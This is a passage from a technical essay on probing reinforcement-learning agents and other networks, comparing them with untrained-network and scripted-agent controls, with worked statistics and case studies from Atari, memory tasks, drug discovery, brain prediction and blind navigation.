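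Reverse R² can also favour the random network. On dSprites, a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, it was 0.61 for random DINOv3 and only 0.09 for the pretrained version, although the pretrained network had the higher forward R². In such simple images, a few factors explain much of the pixel variation, so a random network that stays close to its input can score well. On 3D Shapes, a similar dataset, the raw pixels alone had a reverse R² of 0.84. Studies that use reverse R² on an agent should therefore also measure it on the agent's raw observations. Which version of DINOv3 had the higher reverse R² on 3D Shapes also depended on how the researchers coded the factors as numbers.

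### Place-like units in untrained networks

Random networks can also contain single units that look specialised. In rats and other animals, place cells fire at particular locations, head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way, and border cells fire near walls. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports that image-recognition networks contain units that meet published criteria for all three types, even when their weights are random.

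The researchers placed a virtual camera at 289 points on a grid in a simulated laboratory and took 24 views at each point. They passed each image separately through several networks, including the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They then used linear regression to predict the camera's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall from the networks' activations. For every network, trained or untrained, the predictions were much better than guesses that ignored the image. In the trained networks, removing the units most like place cells had about the same small effect on location predictions as removing the same number of units at random.

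Random features could explain much of the decoding, because the view changes fairly smoothly as the camera moves and the test mostly required interpolation. When 30% of the grid points are in the training set, about 94% of test points away from the edges have at least one immediate neighbour in that set, counting diagonals. The comparison also lacked a probe on the raw pixels, so it doesn't show how much a random network adds to what a probe could decode from the image alone.

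Three reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected mainly to the paper's conclusions about the brain. One suspected that the result depended on the room, whose wall patterns were distinctive enough for simple visual filters to identify a location. That reviewer also pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep their tuning in the dark, whereas units driven only by images should lose it.

Another reviewer argued that the tuning was weaker than in real cells and the criteria were less strict. Most of the tuned units responded to a combination of place and heading, and some apparent border cells seemed to respond to a wall seen from a specific angle. The reviewer was also not surprised that a linear decoder could find position in many weakly tuned units. To support strong claims about the brain, the researchers would have to show that real spatial cells carry no more information than the random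 networks.

The researchers replied that they meant the networks as a null model, not a model of the brain, and planned to test other environments and blurred images. The objections seriously weaken the claim that spatial cells are superfluous in animals, but they weaken the case for using untrained networks as a control for probes much less. That use requires the quantitative comparison that the reviewer asked for.

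*Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* reports that a random network with feedback inhibition matches real place cells more closely. Its units reproduce remapping, in which a cell's preferred location changes independently from one environment to another. This requires no learning, but activity must be sparse and normalised across the network. The architecture can therefore matter a great deal even when all the weights are random.

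## Building an untrained control and what such controls have found

Probes of random networks can score well on visible objects and recent cues, so a trained agent's probe score has to be compared with an untrained control's. The difference between the two scores, called the training gain, depends on how the researcher builds the control.

A chance floor can't replace an untrained control. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed, by comparison with shuffled targets, that their world models encoded position accurately, but an encoder with random weights might have done so too. We would have to probe such an encoder to learn how much training contributed.

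### Replaying episodes through random weights

1. Record episodes from the trained agent, and store everything its network receives. This may include its previous actions and rewards as well as its observations.
2. Build a network with the same architecture, and draw its weights with the initialisation that the training code used. If the agent's own weights from before its first update still exist, use those.
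3. Feed the stored inputs through this network in order. Reset its hidden state wherever the agent's was reset, and ignore the actions it would have chosen.
4. Store its activity at the same layer and the same time steps.
5. Fit the same kind of probe, with the same labels, the same training and test episodes, and the same tuning procedure.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with several random draws.

Replay gives both networks the same behavioural clues, such as the corridor agent's drift to one side after a red cue, so much of the effect of these clues cancels out of the gain. Replay does not test what an untrained policy would see if it chose its own actions.

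In step 5, the tuning procedure should be the same for the trained agent and the control, but it may pick different settings for each. Kutluozen and colleagues found that, in image networks, a penalty on probe weights that suits the trained network can be far too strong for a random one. Similarly, a researcher who tries twelve layers and reports the one where the trained agent scores highest should also report the control's highest-scoring layer, or else fix the layer in advance.

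The control is cheap, since it needs no training. Twenty random networks cost only twenty passes through the recorded episodes and twenty probe fits.

### An interval for the training gain

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ agents with different seeds and keeps each one's initial weights. Each agent then has its own control, and the average gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(s_i^{\text{trained}} - s_i^{\text{untrained}}\right).$$

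If the gains of five corridor agents are 15, 9, 20, 12 and 19 percentage points, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 4.6, which gives a standard t-interval of about 9 to 21 points for the mean gain. If each agent supplied its own episodes, the spread among the five gains already includes chance variation in which episodes ended up in the test set, as well as differences between training runs.

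A researcher with only one trained agent can still test whether its score is unusual among random networks. If the agent outscores each of 20 untrained controls, the same reasoning as in a label-shuffling test gives a $p$ of 1/21, or just under 0.05. This supports a claim about that agent, but it doesn't show that another training run would give a similar gain.

### Which random network?

"Untrained" can describe several networks, and the gain means something different with each.

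| Control network | What the gain measures |
|---|---|
| The agent's own initial weights | Everything that training changed in that network |
| A fresh random draw | The same, plus differences between random draws |
| The trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | The arrangement of the weights, apart from their sizes |
| Pretrained parts kept, the rest random | Training on the agent's own task |
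| An early checkpoint | Training after that point |

**Weight scale** matters most in recurrent networks, because it controls how quickly old inputs fade. A single linear unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 keeps 35% of a cue's effect after ten steps. With a weight of 0.5 it keeps 0.1%, which a little noise would hide. In an LSTM, a common recurrent network, a forget gate also controls fading by setting the fraction of memory kept at each step. If the weights are small and the gate's bias starts at 0, that fraction is about one half. Some implementations start the bias at 1, which raises the fraction to about 0.73 and leaves roughly 4% of the cue after ten steps instead of 0.1%. A control built with defaults from a different library than the agent's may therefore retain much less of a cue than the agent did before training.

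The agent's own initialisation is the correct control for measuring what training added. To claim that a feature *requires* learned weights, a researcher should try several initialisation scales and compare the agent with the best of them.

Normalisation layers can disable a control. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using a mean and variance that the network accumulates during training. A new network has placeholder values, usually 0 and 1, which may not suit its activity. Copying the trained network's values is no better, because they describe different activity. The researcher should instead pass the probe's training episodes through the random network once to collect its own statistics. Layer normalisation avoids the problem because it calculates its statistics from the current activity. Many agents also rescale their observations using running averages, and the control should receive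 the same rescaled observations. Otherwise a single large input, such as a step counter that reaches 800, could dominate the others.

**Shuffled trained weights** keep the sizes that training produced but destroy their arrangement. If training enlarged the recurrent weights, a shuffled copy may hold a cue for longer than a newly initialized network does, which would make the trained agent's gain over the copy smaller. Shuffling is useful for testing whether the agent's memory depends on a particular pattern of connections. But the shuffled network isn't untrained, and it can perform worse than a randomly initialized one. Some networks start with orthogonal recurrent weights, which preserve old inputs well, and shuffling the entries removes that property.

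**Pretrained parts** add a second source of learned information. If an agent uses an image encoder that someone else trained on photographs, randomising the whole network credits the agent's training with whatever the encoder already knew. The total gain splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{random}} = (s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{pretrained}}) + (s_{\text{pretrained}} - s_{\text{random}}).$$

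If a probe scores 0.95 on the trained agent, 0.90 on the pretrained model it was built from, and 0.70 on an untrained network, the total gain is 0.25, of which the agent's own training contributed only 0.05. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared a robot policy with its underlying vision-language model, which addresses only the agent's own training. A full account also needs a comparison between the pretrained model and an untrained network.

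**Early checkpoints** can be poor substitutes for an untrained network. An agent may learn an easy feature in its first few thousand updates, and comparing it with a checkpoint from after that point will hide the gain. Researchers may be drawn to early checkpoints because they often save them and seldom save the initial weights. Checkpoints are more useful in a series, where they can show when a feature appeared. Replaying the same episodes through every checkpoint separates changes in the weights from changes in what the agent sees.

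### When the untrained score leaves no room

If an untrained network scores 0.97 on a measure with a maximum of 1, training can't raise the score by more than 0.03. With 300 test episodes, an untrained network with an accuracy of 0.97 makes nine errors and a trained agent with 0.99 makes three, a difference of only six episodes. A small gain near the maximum is therefore weak evidence that training did little.

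Solving this requires a harder measurement, and there are several ways to make one. Rescaling the result isn't enough. Reporting that training removed two thirds of the errors sounds more impressive, but the difference is still the same six episodes.

- **Longer delays.** The researcher can probe for the cue 50 steps after it disappears instead of five. This helps only if the observations in between vary and the trained agent can handle the delay.
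- **Added noise.** Noise in the later observations, or in the stored hidden states, hides weak traces first.
- **Fewer probe examples.** A probe fitted to 20 episodes instead of 700 finds a feature only if it is easy to extract. Voita and Titov's online code, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, measures the same thing over a range of dataset sizes.
- **Smaller probes.** The probe can be limited to ten units, or to the ten directions in which the hidden state varies most. This also penalises an agent that spreads a learned feature thinly across many units.
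- **Features that need computation.** An example is whether two past cues matched, provided that the agent's task depends on it.

Adding noise can increase a trained network's gain in probe accuracy over an untrained one. Suppose we scale the two networks so that their activity has equal variance. Along the direction that each probe uses, the average states after red and blue cues are 2 units apart in the trained network and 0.5 apart in the untrained one. If individual states vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, probe accuracy is almost 100% for the trained network and 99.4% for the untrained one. If added noise raises the standard deviation to 0.5, the accuracies fall to 97.7% and 69.1%, so the gain grows from 0.6 to 28.6 percentage points.

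Both networks contained the cue all along. The larger gain shows that the trained network separates the two colours more widely, which makes its memory more robust. The size of the gain depends on the amount of noise, so it is better to report scores over a range of noise levels than at one.

This freedom also lets a researcher keep adjusting the test until the trained agent outscores the untrained networks. A simple safeguard is to set the difficulty using only untrained networks, for instance by choosing the delay at which they score about 0.75, before probing the trained agents.

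### A random column in an Atari benchmark

Anand and colleagues reported an untrained control alongside every learned representation in their 2019 benchmark, and they also estimated how much room there was above it. They compared several ways of training an image encoder on Atari frames without rewards or labels. Every encoder had the same basic architecture and turned a frame into 256 numbers, from which linear probes predicted the game's variables. These are the mean F1 scores over 22 games, on frames from random play:

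| Encoder | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 |
| Random weights | 0.44 |
| Trained to compress and reconstruct frames (VAE) | 0.40 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.58 |
| Trained to recognise later frames (CPC) | 0.61 |
| Trained to match patches of successive frames (ST-DIM) | 0.68 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 |

ST-DIM, the method the paper introduced, beat the majority guess by 0.54. An encoder with random weights beat it by 0.30, so training added 0.24. The encoder in the last row was trained on the same labels that the probes had to predict, so its score is a practical ceiling for this architecture. That ceiling is about 0.38 above the random encoder's score, and ST-DIM achieved nearly two thirds of that gain.

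Training can also remove information. The VAE's average gain was −0.04, and on the road-crossing game Freeway it scored 0.01, compared with 0.50 for random weights. Anand and colleagues point out that leaving out a small object adds little to the training loss in methods of this kind, because the object covers few pixels.

The averages combine very different results across features and games. For small objects, such as balls and missiles, random weights scored 0.19, barely above the majority guess of 0.14, while ST-DIM scored 0.51. For scores, clocks and other displays, random weights reached 0.58. ST-DIM's gain was 0.64 on Pong but only 0.02 on River Raid.

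These encoders learned from images alone, so the scores in the table don't show what learning from reward adds to an agent's representation. This is also true of the second version of the test, for which a trained player supplied frames.

### A memory study with one saturated control

Malegaonkar and colleagues used an untrained control to study agents that did learn from reward. They had found that a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states could greatly improve performance on memory tasks, and they wanted to know whether the bonus worked by improving what the agents' memories encoded. They wrote down six predictions before fitting any probes.

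The two tasks were MysteryPath and MemoryS13. In MysteryPath, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which tiles were safe. The probe predicted whether a neighbouring tile that the agent had already tested was on the path. In MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. The probe predicted which object it had seen.

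The experiment trained three recurrent architectures (GRU, LSTM and GatedDeltaNet) with and without the bonus on three combinations of task and reward, giving 18 conditions with two training seeds each. The hidden states came from replaying a fixed set of 200 evaluation episodes on the final checkpoint for every condition. A logistic probe was fitted to 70% of the episodes, with 15% used to tune its penalty and the remaining 15% to test it.

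Three controls accompanied the probes, with these AUROC scores:

| Control | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.48–0.51 | About 0.50 |
| Current observation only | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 0.55–0.60 | 0.94–1.00 |

With shuffled labels, 33 of the 36 individual fits scored within 0.08 of 0.5, as expected. The other three scored below that range, which suggests noise in small test sets rather than leakage.

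On MysteryPath, the observation baseline was above chance because the game visibly marks the tiles the agent has tested. The untrained network scored about the same as this baseline, so its random memory added little. A trained agent could have scored up to 0.4 higher than the untrained network.

On MemoryS13, the current observation revealed almost nothing about the object, but the untrained network retained information about it almost perfectly. The trained networks' probe scores also stayed high no matter how long ago the object had left the view, so choosing later steps from the same episodes would not have made the test much harder.

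The bonus changed the trained agents' probe scores by these amounts:

| Task and reward | GRU | LSTM | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MysteryPath, reward only at the goal | −0.031 | −0.051 | +0.016 |
| MysteryPath, reward for each step of progress | +0.003 | +0.001 | −0.020 |
| MemoryS13, reward for the correct choice | +0.048 | +0.086 | 0.000 |

With reward only at the goal, the bonus raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate on MysteryPath from 0.17 to more than 0.6, but raised its probe score by only 0.016. The prediction that the bonus would make the path easier to decode failed, even though the control had left plenty of room for the probe score to rise. This result is only suggestive because it comes from two seeds and one linear probe, and the agents might have stored the path in a form that this probe could not decode.

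The researchers also predicted that the bonus would make the object in MemoryS13 easier to decode, but they graded this prediction "not evaluable" because of the untrained network's score. Without the bonus, the GRU and LSTM scored 0.928 and 0.876, both below the untrained range, so they had some room to rise. The changes in the table would bring them to about 0.98 and 0.96. But an untrained network scores just as high, so the increase can't show that the bonus taught the agents to remember. It could equally mean that training without the bonus slightly damaged a memory that the untrained architecture already provides, and that training with the bonus did not.

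Without the bonus, the GRU and LSTM agents failed the task with every seed, although a probe could usually decode which object they had seen. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the agents had trouble using the memory, not forming it. The untrained control supports this conclusion and also suggests that the agents hardly needed to learn to form the memory.

The other predictions had mixed results. As predicted, the bonus didn't make the path easier to decode when the reward already tracked progress along it. GatedDeltaNet's change was larger than those of the other two networks, as expected, but there was no real increase to compare. The observation baseline was close to chance on only one task. Probe scores correlated with success, but the researchers dismissed the correlation because it came from differences between the two environments. Probing a few untrained networks before writing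 the predictions would have shown that the test was saturated while there was still time to change it.

### A molecule-building policy and its untrained twin

The untrained control had a larger effect on the conclusions of *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026). The paper studies SynFlowNet, a policy that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its reward was a standard drug-likeness score that combines several simpler properties of a molecule.

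The policy's network turns each molecule into 256 numbers. Linear probes on these numbers predicted eleven properties of 32,054 molecules, some almost perfectly. R² was 0.996 for molecular size, and AUROC was 1.000 for whether the molecule contained a halogen, such as chlorine. Probes on shuffled labels stayed at chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52. These results alone do not show that the policy learned chemistry.

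The first reason for doubt came from a baseline that used no network. A S and colleagues fitted the same probes to counts of atoms and rings, combined with a standard "fingerprint" that lists a molecule's small fragments. To keep the comparison fair, they removed any count that directly defined the property being predicted. The network scored at most 0.036 above this baseline, and it scored below the baseline on four properties, including drug-likeness.

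They then built the same network with random weights and gave it the same molecules. Its scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. Training improved the score most for flexibility, a count of the bonds that can rotate. For drug-likeness, which the policy was trained to maximise, R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The untrained network predicted size slightly better than the trained one.

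For size and halogens this is partly a ceiling effect, since a trained network can't improve much on 0.996 or 1.000. That doesn't explain drug-likeness, where the untrained score was 0.419 below the maximum. The probes on counts and fingerprints reached only 0.61, because drug-likeness is a nonlinear function of simpler properties. The trained network could have computed drug-likeness internally and made it linearly readable, but it evidently did not.

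The trained policy produces high-scoring molecules and the untrained one can't, so A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are insensitive to what training accomplished. The input molecule determines all eleven probed properties, and none concerns the policy's job of choosing the next reaction. Probing for the reward that the best available reaction would eventually lead to might give a different result.

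The original trained weights no longer exist, but the researchers could still run the control because they had stored the trained network's activity, and building an untrained version requires only the architecture. They could not recover the policy's own starting weights, and they drew new random weights only once, so their error bars cover different splits of the molecules but not different random networks.

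They ran the untrained control only on a random split. Molecules from one policy often share a core structure, so the researchers also tested the trained network on molecules whose cores never appeared in the probe's training data. On this harder split, the baseline's R² for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the trained network's hardly changed, putting it ahead by 0.019. An untrained network's score might also hardly change, so the lead may not reflect learned chemistry that generalises. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this. They also haven't run the control on a separate set of nonlinear probes for chemical groups, many of which had an AUROC above 0.9.

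### A large gap in predicting brain activity

Untrained networks sometimes perform much worse than trained ones. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, found a large gap when they used language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games. Their method was close to probing, although the target was a brain signal rather than a feature of the environment. They recorded a model's activity, fitted a regularised linear regression from it to the signal, and scored the predictions on game levels left out of the fit.

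The participants learned unfamiliar grid-based games inside an MRI scanner. The researchers then replayed the recorded games to each model as text. At every step, they gave the model what the player had seen and stored its activity at the last input token, before it produced any output. The regression also included the player's button presses, the identity of the game and level, and the time, so that information in those variables would not be attributed to the model.

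Each of three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 had a control with the same architecture but random weights. The trained models' correlations with brain activity were 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as the controls'. The difference was significant across the 21 participants in this part of the study ($p < 10^{-11}$).

The correlations were small, with the best models reaching about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas of the brain, where the signal was strongest. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variance. Brain scans are noisy, and the researchers could not estimate the score a perfect model would reach, because no two players took the same path through a game. If a trained model scores 0.08 and a random one 0.012, the ratio is 6.7 but the gain from training is 0.068. Both should be reported, because the ratio can be very large only because the control is close to zero.

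Some details of the comparison may have favoured the trained models. In the main comparison, the random network was probed at the layer where the trained model did best. Using the last token could also matter, because a random transformer has not learned which parts of a long text to attend to, so its activity there may hold only a faint mixture of everything before it. Averaging over all the tokens might give the random network a higher score. The significance test also treats the participants as the sample, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with another random draw of the weights. The ratios were similar for three model sizes, which makes a lucky draw unlikely, and none of these points seems large enough to explain a sixfold difference.

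This gain came from the models' original training, which was mostly on text. They had no training on these games, and they processed recorded play without choosing actions. Memory of earlier play seemed to contribute little, because cutting the visible history to a tenth of its length barely changed the scores. Training probably added a better description of the current situation.

Botos and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents trained on the games. These agents did much worse, and their activity predicted the brain signal only about as well as the activity of a language model with random weights.

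## Random and scripted agents as controls

Replaying a trained agent's episodes through an untrained network gives both networks the same inputs, but training has already shaped those inputs. A trained agent heads for the goal and avoids dead ends, so its episodes contain different states from an untrained agent's. A mechanical agent, which follows a fixed rule and has learned nothing, can supply episodes that training did not affect.

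### How behaviour changes a probe score

An agent's behaviour determines how often a feature takes each value, and therefore changes the chance floor. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared recordings from the beginning and end of an agent's training on nine Atari games. In Krull, 13.2% of the early states and 41.7% of the late ones brought a reward, so always guessing "no reward" would be right 86.8% of the time on the early recordings and 58.3% on the late ones. In Frostbite, the share of rewarded states fell from 4.2% to 2.9%.

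An agent's behaviour changes the variance of a continuous feature, which is the denominator in R². Suppose a probe's predictions of an agent's position have a mean squared error of 1 in every episode. If the agent crosses the whole room, so that its position has a standard deviation of 5 cells, R² is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. If it stays near the start, with a standard deviation of 2 cells, R² is 0.75, even though the hidden state is equally informative.

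Behaviour can also make a feature easy to predict from something else. If an agent always takes the same route, for example, its position can be predicted from the step count. Behaviour can also reveal which agent is acting. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) reports that in public recordings of simulated robots, simple, medium and expert policies often occupy separate regions of the state space, and several methods could identify the policy from those regions. If a researcher pools recordings from a trained and an untrained agent, a probe may therefore learn to identify the agent and predict the feature values typical of it.

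Using the same recordings for every network removes much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested how well probe scores predicted the later game performance of differently trained image networks. Switching from early to late recordings changed the scores but not their rank correlation with performance. This is reassuring for comparisons on shared recordings, but not for comparisons in which each network is probed on its own recordings.

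### Weights and trajectories

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the data. The researcher records episodes from the trained agent and from a random or scripted agent, then replays both sets through the trained network and an untrained one.

Suppose the mechanical agent in the corridor example walks down the middle whatever the colour of the square, while the trained agent drifts towards one wall after red. A probe for the colour at the junction might give these accuracies:

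| | Trained agent's paths | Mechanical agent's paths |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 95% | 85% |
| Random weights | 80% | 60% |

Only the weights differ within a column, so the columns show that training adds 15 points on the trained agent's paths and 25 on the mechanical agent's. Across its row, where only the data change, the random network scores 20 points lower on the mechanical agent's paths because the distance to the wall no longer predicts the colour. Its remaining 10 points above chance come from a trace of the colour that the architecture happens to preserve without training.

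Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one gives 35 points, which mixes both effects:

$$95 - 60 = (95 - 80) + (80 - 60) = (95 - 85) + (85 - 60).$$

A researcher who let each network choose its own actions would be making much the same comparison, and might credit all 35 points to training. The two ways of splitting the total give training different shares because the effects interact. The trained agent's drift helps the random network more than the trained one, which already encodes most of the colour information.

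Each cell needs its own probe, fitted to the same number of episodes, and its own chance floor. If some values of a feature are common in one set of paths and rare in the other, the researcher should resample the steps so that the two distributions match. Fitting the probe on one column and scoring it on the other tests whether the network encodes the feature the same way on both sets of paths.

Anand and colleagues published three of the four cells for their Atari benchmark. The learned features came from an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the table gives the mean F1 score over 22 games:

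| | Trained player's frames | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent's features | 0.27 | Not reported |
| Random weights | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Majority guess | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The PPO features scored 0.17 lower than the random network did on frames from random play. The difference in weights, measured on the same frames, accounts for 0.11 of that gap. The change of frames accounts for the other 0.06, half of which could come from the lower majority floor. The PPO features still did worse than random weights on average, but the results varied by game. They scored 0.66 against 0.25 in Tennis, and 0.07 against 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent earned no reward. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. Testing the PPO features on frames from random play, the missing comparison, would show whether they are also poor on states that the PPO agent seldom reaches.

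### Inputs the network never met in training

The paths in the mechanical column may give the trained network sequences unlike any in its training. An agent that always walks purposefully to the junction may never have stood still for forty steps or circled the same pillar. On such paths, its hidden state could drift to unusual values and lose a cue that it would have kept on the agent's own path. In the corridor example, the trained network's drop from 95% to 85% might come from unfamiliar inputs as well as from the missing clue. A network with random weights has no familiar inputs, so this problem will usually make the training gain on mechanical paths look too small.

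One remedy is to mix the two kinds of behaviour. Anand and colleagues' trained player took a random action on 20% of steps to make its frames more varied. A researcher can repeat the test with 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% random actions. A steady decline in the trained network's score is easier to interpret than a single low score at 100%, particularly if the observation baseline is available at every level. It also helps to check whether the hidden states on the new paths fall within the range found in the agent's own episodes.

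### Choosing a mechanical agent

| Mechanical agent | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| Independent random actions | Paths that no cue or goal influences |
| Smoothed random actions | The same, with wider coverage |
| One constant action | Measuring how much elapsed time explains |
| Wall-follower | Long, orderly paths without a map |
| Hand-written planner | Competent behaviour without learning |
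| Finite-state controller | Checking the probing method itself |

**Random actions** are the simplest choice, and Allchin used uniformly random play to check whether an agent's own habits had affected its probe score. However, distant rooms will hardly appear in the data, because a random walker's typical distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 one-cell steps in the open, it is about 10 cells away.

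Making each action resemble the previous one gives wider coverage. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested their world models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with actions from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which in discrete time is

$$a_{t+1} = \rho\, a_t + \sigma\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise. The force on the cart then pushes in one direction for a while before it changes. All the models received the same recorded actions, which makes them comparable. The averages still depend on the choice of process, because the models' prediction errors were largest at high speeds, and a gentler process would have produced fewer of those.

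**A constant action**, such as always stepping forward, makes position a simple function of the step count until the agent meets a wall. If a probe decodes position as well on these paths as on the trained agent's, its score may reflect little more than the step count. **A wall-follower** keeps a wall on one side and travels far without tracking its position, so it is a useful control in tests of spatial memory.

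A planner computes its route with ordinary search, and its paths can look much like a skilled agent's, so replaying them gives the agent fewer unfamiliar inputs. But if the planner reads the goal's location from the simulator and walks straight to a closed room, its movements reveal a fact that the agent could not have observed. A probe on the replayed hidden states may then decode the goal from the direction of travel. A planner that uses only the agent's own observations avoids this leak.

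### A controller with a known memory

With a trained network, nobody knows the correct answer that a probe ought to give. A finite-state controller supplies one. It has a small set of memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them, so the researcher knows exactly what it remembers at every step. To test a probing method on it, the researcher turns its memory into a vector that resembles a hidden state:

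$$m_t = \text{next}(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad h_t = E\,e(m_t) + V o_t + \eta_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory state, $e(m_t)$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking that state, $E$ and $V$ are random matrices, and $\eta_t$ is noise.

A controller for the corridor needs three memory states: no cue yet, red, and blue. Suppose the square also has a shape, circle or star, which the environment picks at random and the controller ignores. At the junction, a probe should predict the colour correctly almost every time if the noise is small, and the shape 50% of the time. Shape accuracy of 65% over many independent test episodes would reveal a fault in the method, such as a split that puts steps from the same episode in both the training and test sets.

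A second controller can test the observation baseline. It moves to the left wall after red and to the right wall after blue, then erases its memory and follows whichever wall is beside it. The probe will still decode the colour, because $h_t$ contains the current view. A sound analysis should attribute that score to the view and conclude that the controller has no memory of the colour.

Weakening the planted memory also shows how faint a memory the probe would miss. Suppose the colour shifts a hidden state of 200 numbers by half a standard deviation of the noise. A probe with ideal weights would be right 60% of the time, but one that learned its 200 weights from 700 episodes would be right only about 54% of the time, which is too close to chance to distinguish reliably with 300 test episodes. A null result on a real agent with the same amount of data would therefore be weak evidence against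 a faint memory.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check on their probes of a coding agent. They ran the same procedure on a feature that encoded the outcome, which it should detect, and on Gaussian noise and shuffled labels, where it should detect nothing. Passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a trained network may store its memory in a form the tests don't cover.

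### Why an untrained policy is not a random walker

*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) shows that an untrained network choosing its own actions often follows a nearly straight path rather than behaving randomly. A smooth network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so after a small move it chooses nearly the same action again.

The analysis uses a toy model in which the network maps the agent's position $s_t$ to an action and the environment is deterministic. Let $c$ be the first action, $\delta$ the longest possible step, $L_\pi$ the fastest rate at which the network's action can change with position, and $L_a$ the fastest rate at which the next position can change with the action. If the dynamics do not themselves magnify differences in position, then

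$$\lvert (s_t - s_0) - ct \rvert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta L_a L_\pi t^2.$$

After $t$ steps the agent is at most $\delta t$ from its start, so its action can differ from the first one by at most $L_\pi \delta t$. Summing these differences over all steps gives the bound. With steps of one unit, $L_a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.01$, the path strays at most half a unit from a straight line in the first 10 steps. Over 100 steps the limit is 50 units, so the path may curve a great deal. In simulations, standard-sized networks with two hidden layers of 256 units produced smooth, directed paths of this kind.

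If the agent's weights are redrawn at random at every step, its successive actions no longer agree, and it diffuses. For a very wide network with ReLU units, the typical step also grows with distance from the origin, so a few runs travel very far. Adamczyk derives a long-run density that falls as $1/r^d$ at distance $r$ in $d$ dimensions. This density falls too slowly to have a finite integral, so it can't be an exact long-run distribution, but the simulated paths did spread widely. When the space was divided by a barrier with a narrow opening, agents with fixed weights often missed the opening, while agents with redrawn weights eventually got through, but slowly.

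For probing, a nearly straight path is a poor substitute for random exploration. If every episode starts at the same point, the step count nearly determines the agent's position. Each random network also moves the agent in a different direction, so scores will vary between networks for reasons unrelated to memory.

Many agents, however, choose among a few discrete actions by sampling from probabilities, and some training code deliberately starts these probabilities close to uniform. Before training, such an agent behaves much like a random walker. If the researcher always takes the agent's most probable action, the agent may walk into the first wall and stay there. "The untrained agent's own trajectories" can therefore refer to very different data, and a mechanical agent with a stated rule is easier to reproduce.

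### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* uses both a scripted comparator and an untrained control. The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses towards a goal whose coordinates they knew. They sensed only their own position and heading relative to the start, with no vision, touch or hearing. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop, and had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. Their memory was a three-layer LSTM.

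After about two billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 episodes in houses they had never entered. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero. In earlier work, an agent with a depth camera had a similar success rate (94.0%) but a higher path efficiency (83.0%).

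The blind agents spent most of their time near walls, so they might have learned only to follow walls. The researchers compared them with "Bug", a family of hand-written algorithms inspired by insects. A Bug agent heads straight for the goal until it meets a wall, follows the wall to the other side, and continues. It mainly struggles to choose between turning left and right at the wall, so one version received the better direction from an oracle. This clairvoyant Bug always reached the goal, but with an efficiency of only 46%. Wall-following of this kind therefore can't explain the blind agents' shorter paths.

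A version of the agent without memory almost never succeeded. When the researchers limited the trained agent's memory to its most recent observations, performance rose with the limit up to about 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that this test put the agent outside its training conditions, since it had to act as if the episode had just begun somewhere else. Agents trained with a fixed limit did better than the original agent restricted to the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could train, they did worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

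To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent travel from a start to a goal, then gave its final hidden state to a second agent at the same start. The second agent had the same design but had been trained separately to use such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. It cut out detours and sometimes crossed areas that the first agent had never entered, and it did equally well going from goal to start.

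Two controls show that roughly 9 points of the apparent 22-point benefit don't come from the transplanted content. One group of second agents started with an empty memory, and another received the memory of an untrained network moved along the trained agent's path. Agents given the trained memory beat both groups by 13 points, which puts the controls at about 72%. Part of the 9 points comes from leaving out the episodes that the first agent failed, which alone would raise the first agent's average to about 66%.

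The untrained memory was no better than an empty one. This is good evidence that training made the memory useful, but these paths often took hundreds of steps, so a random network initialised to retain inputs for longer would have been a stronger control.

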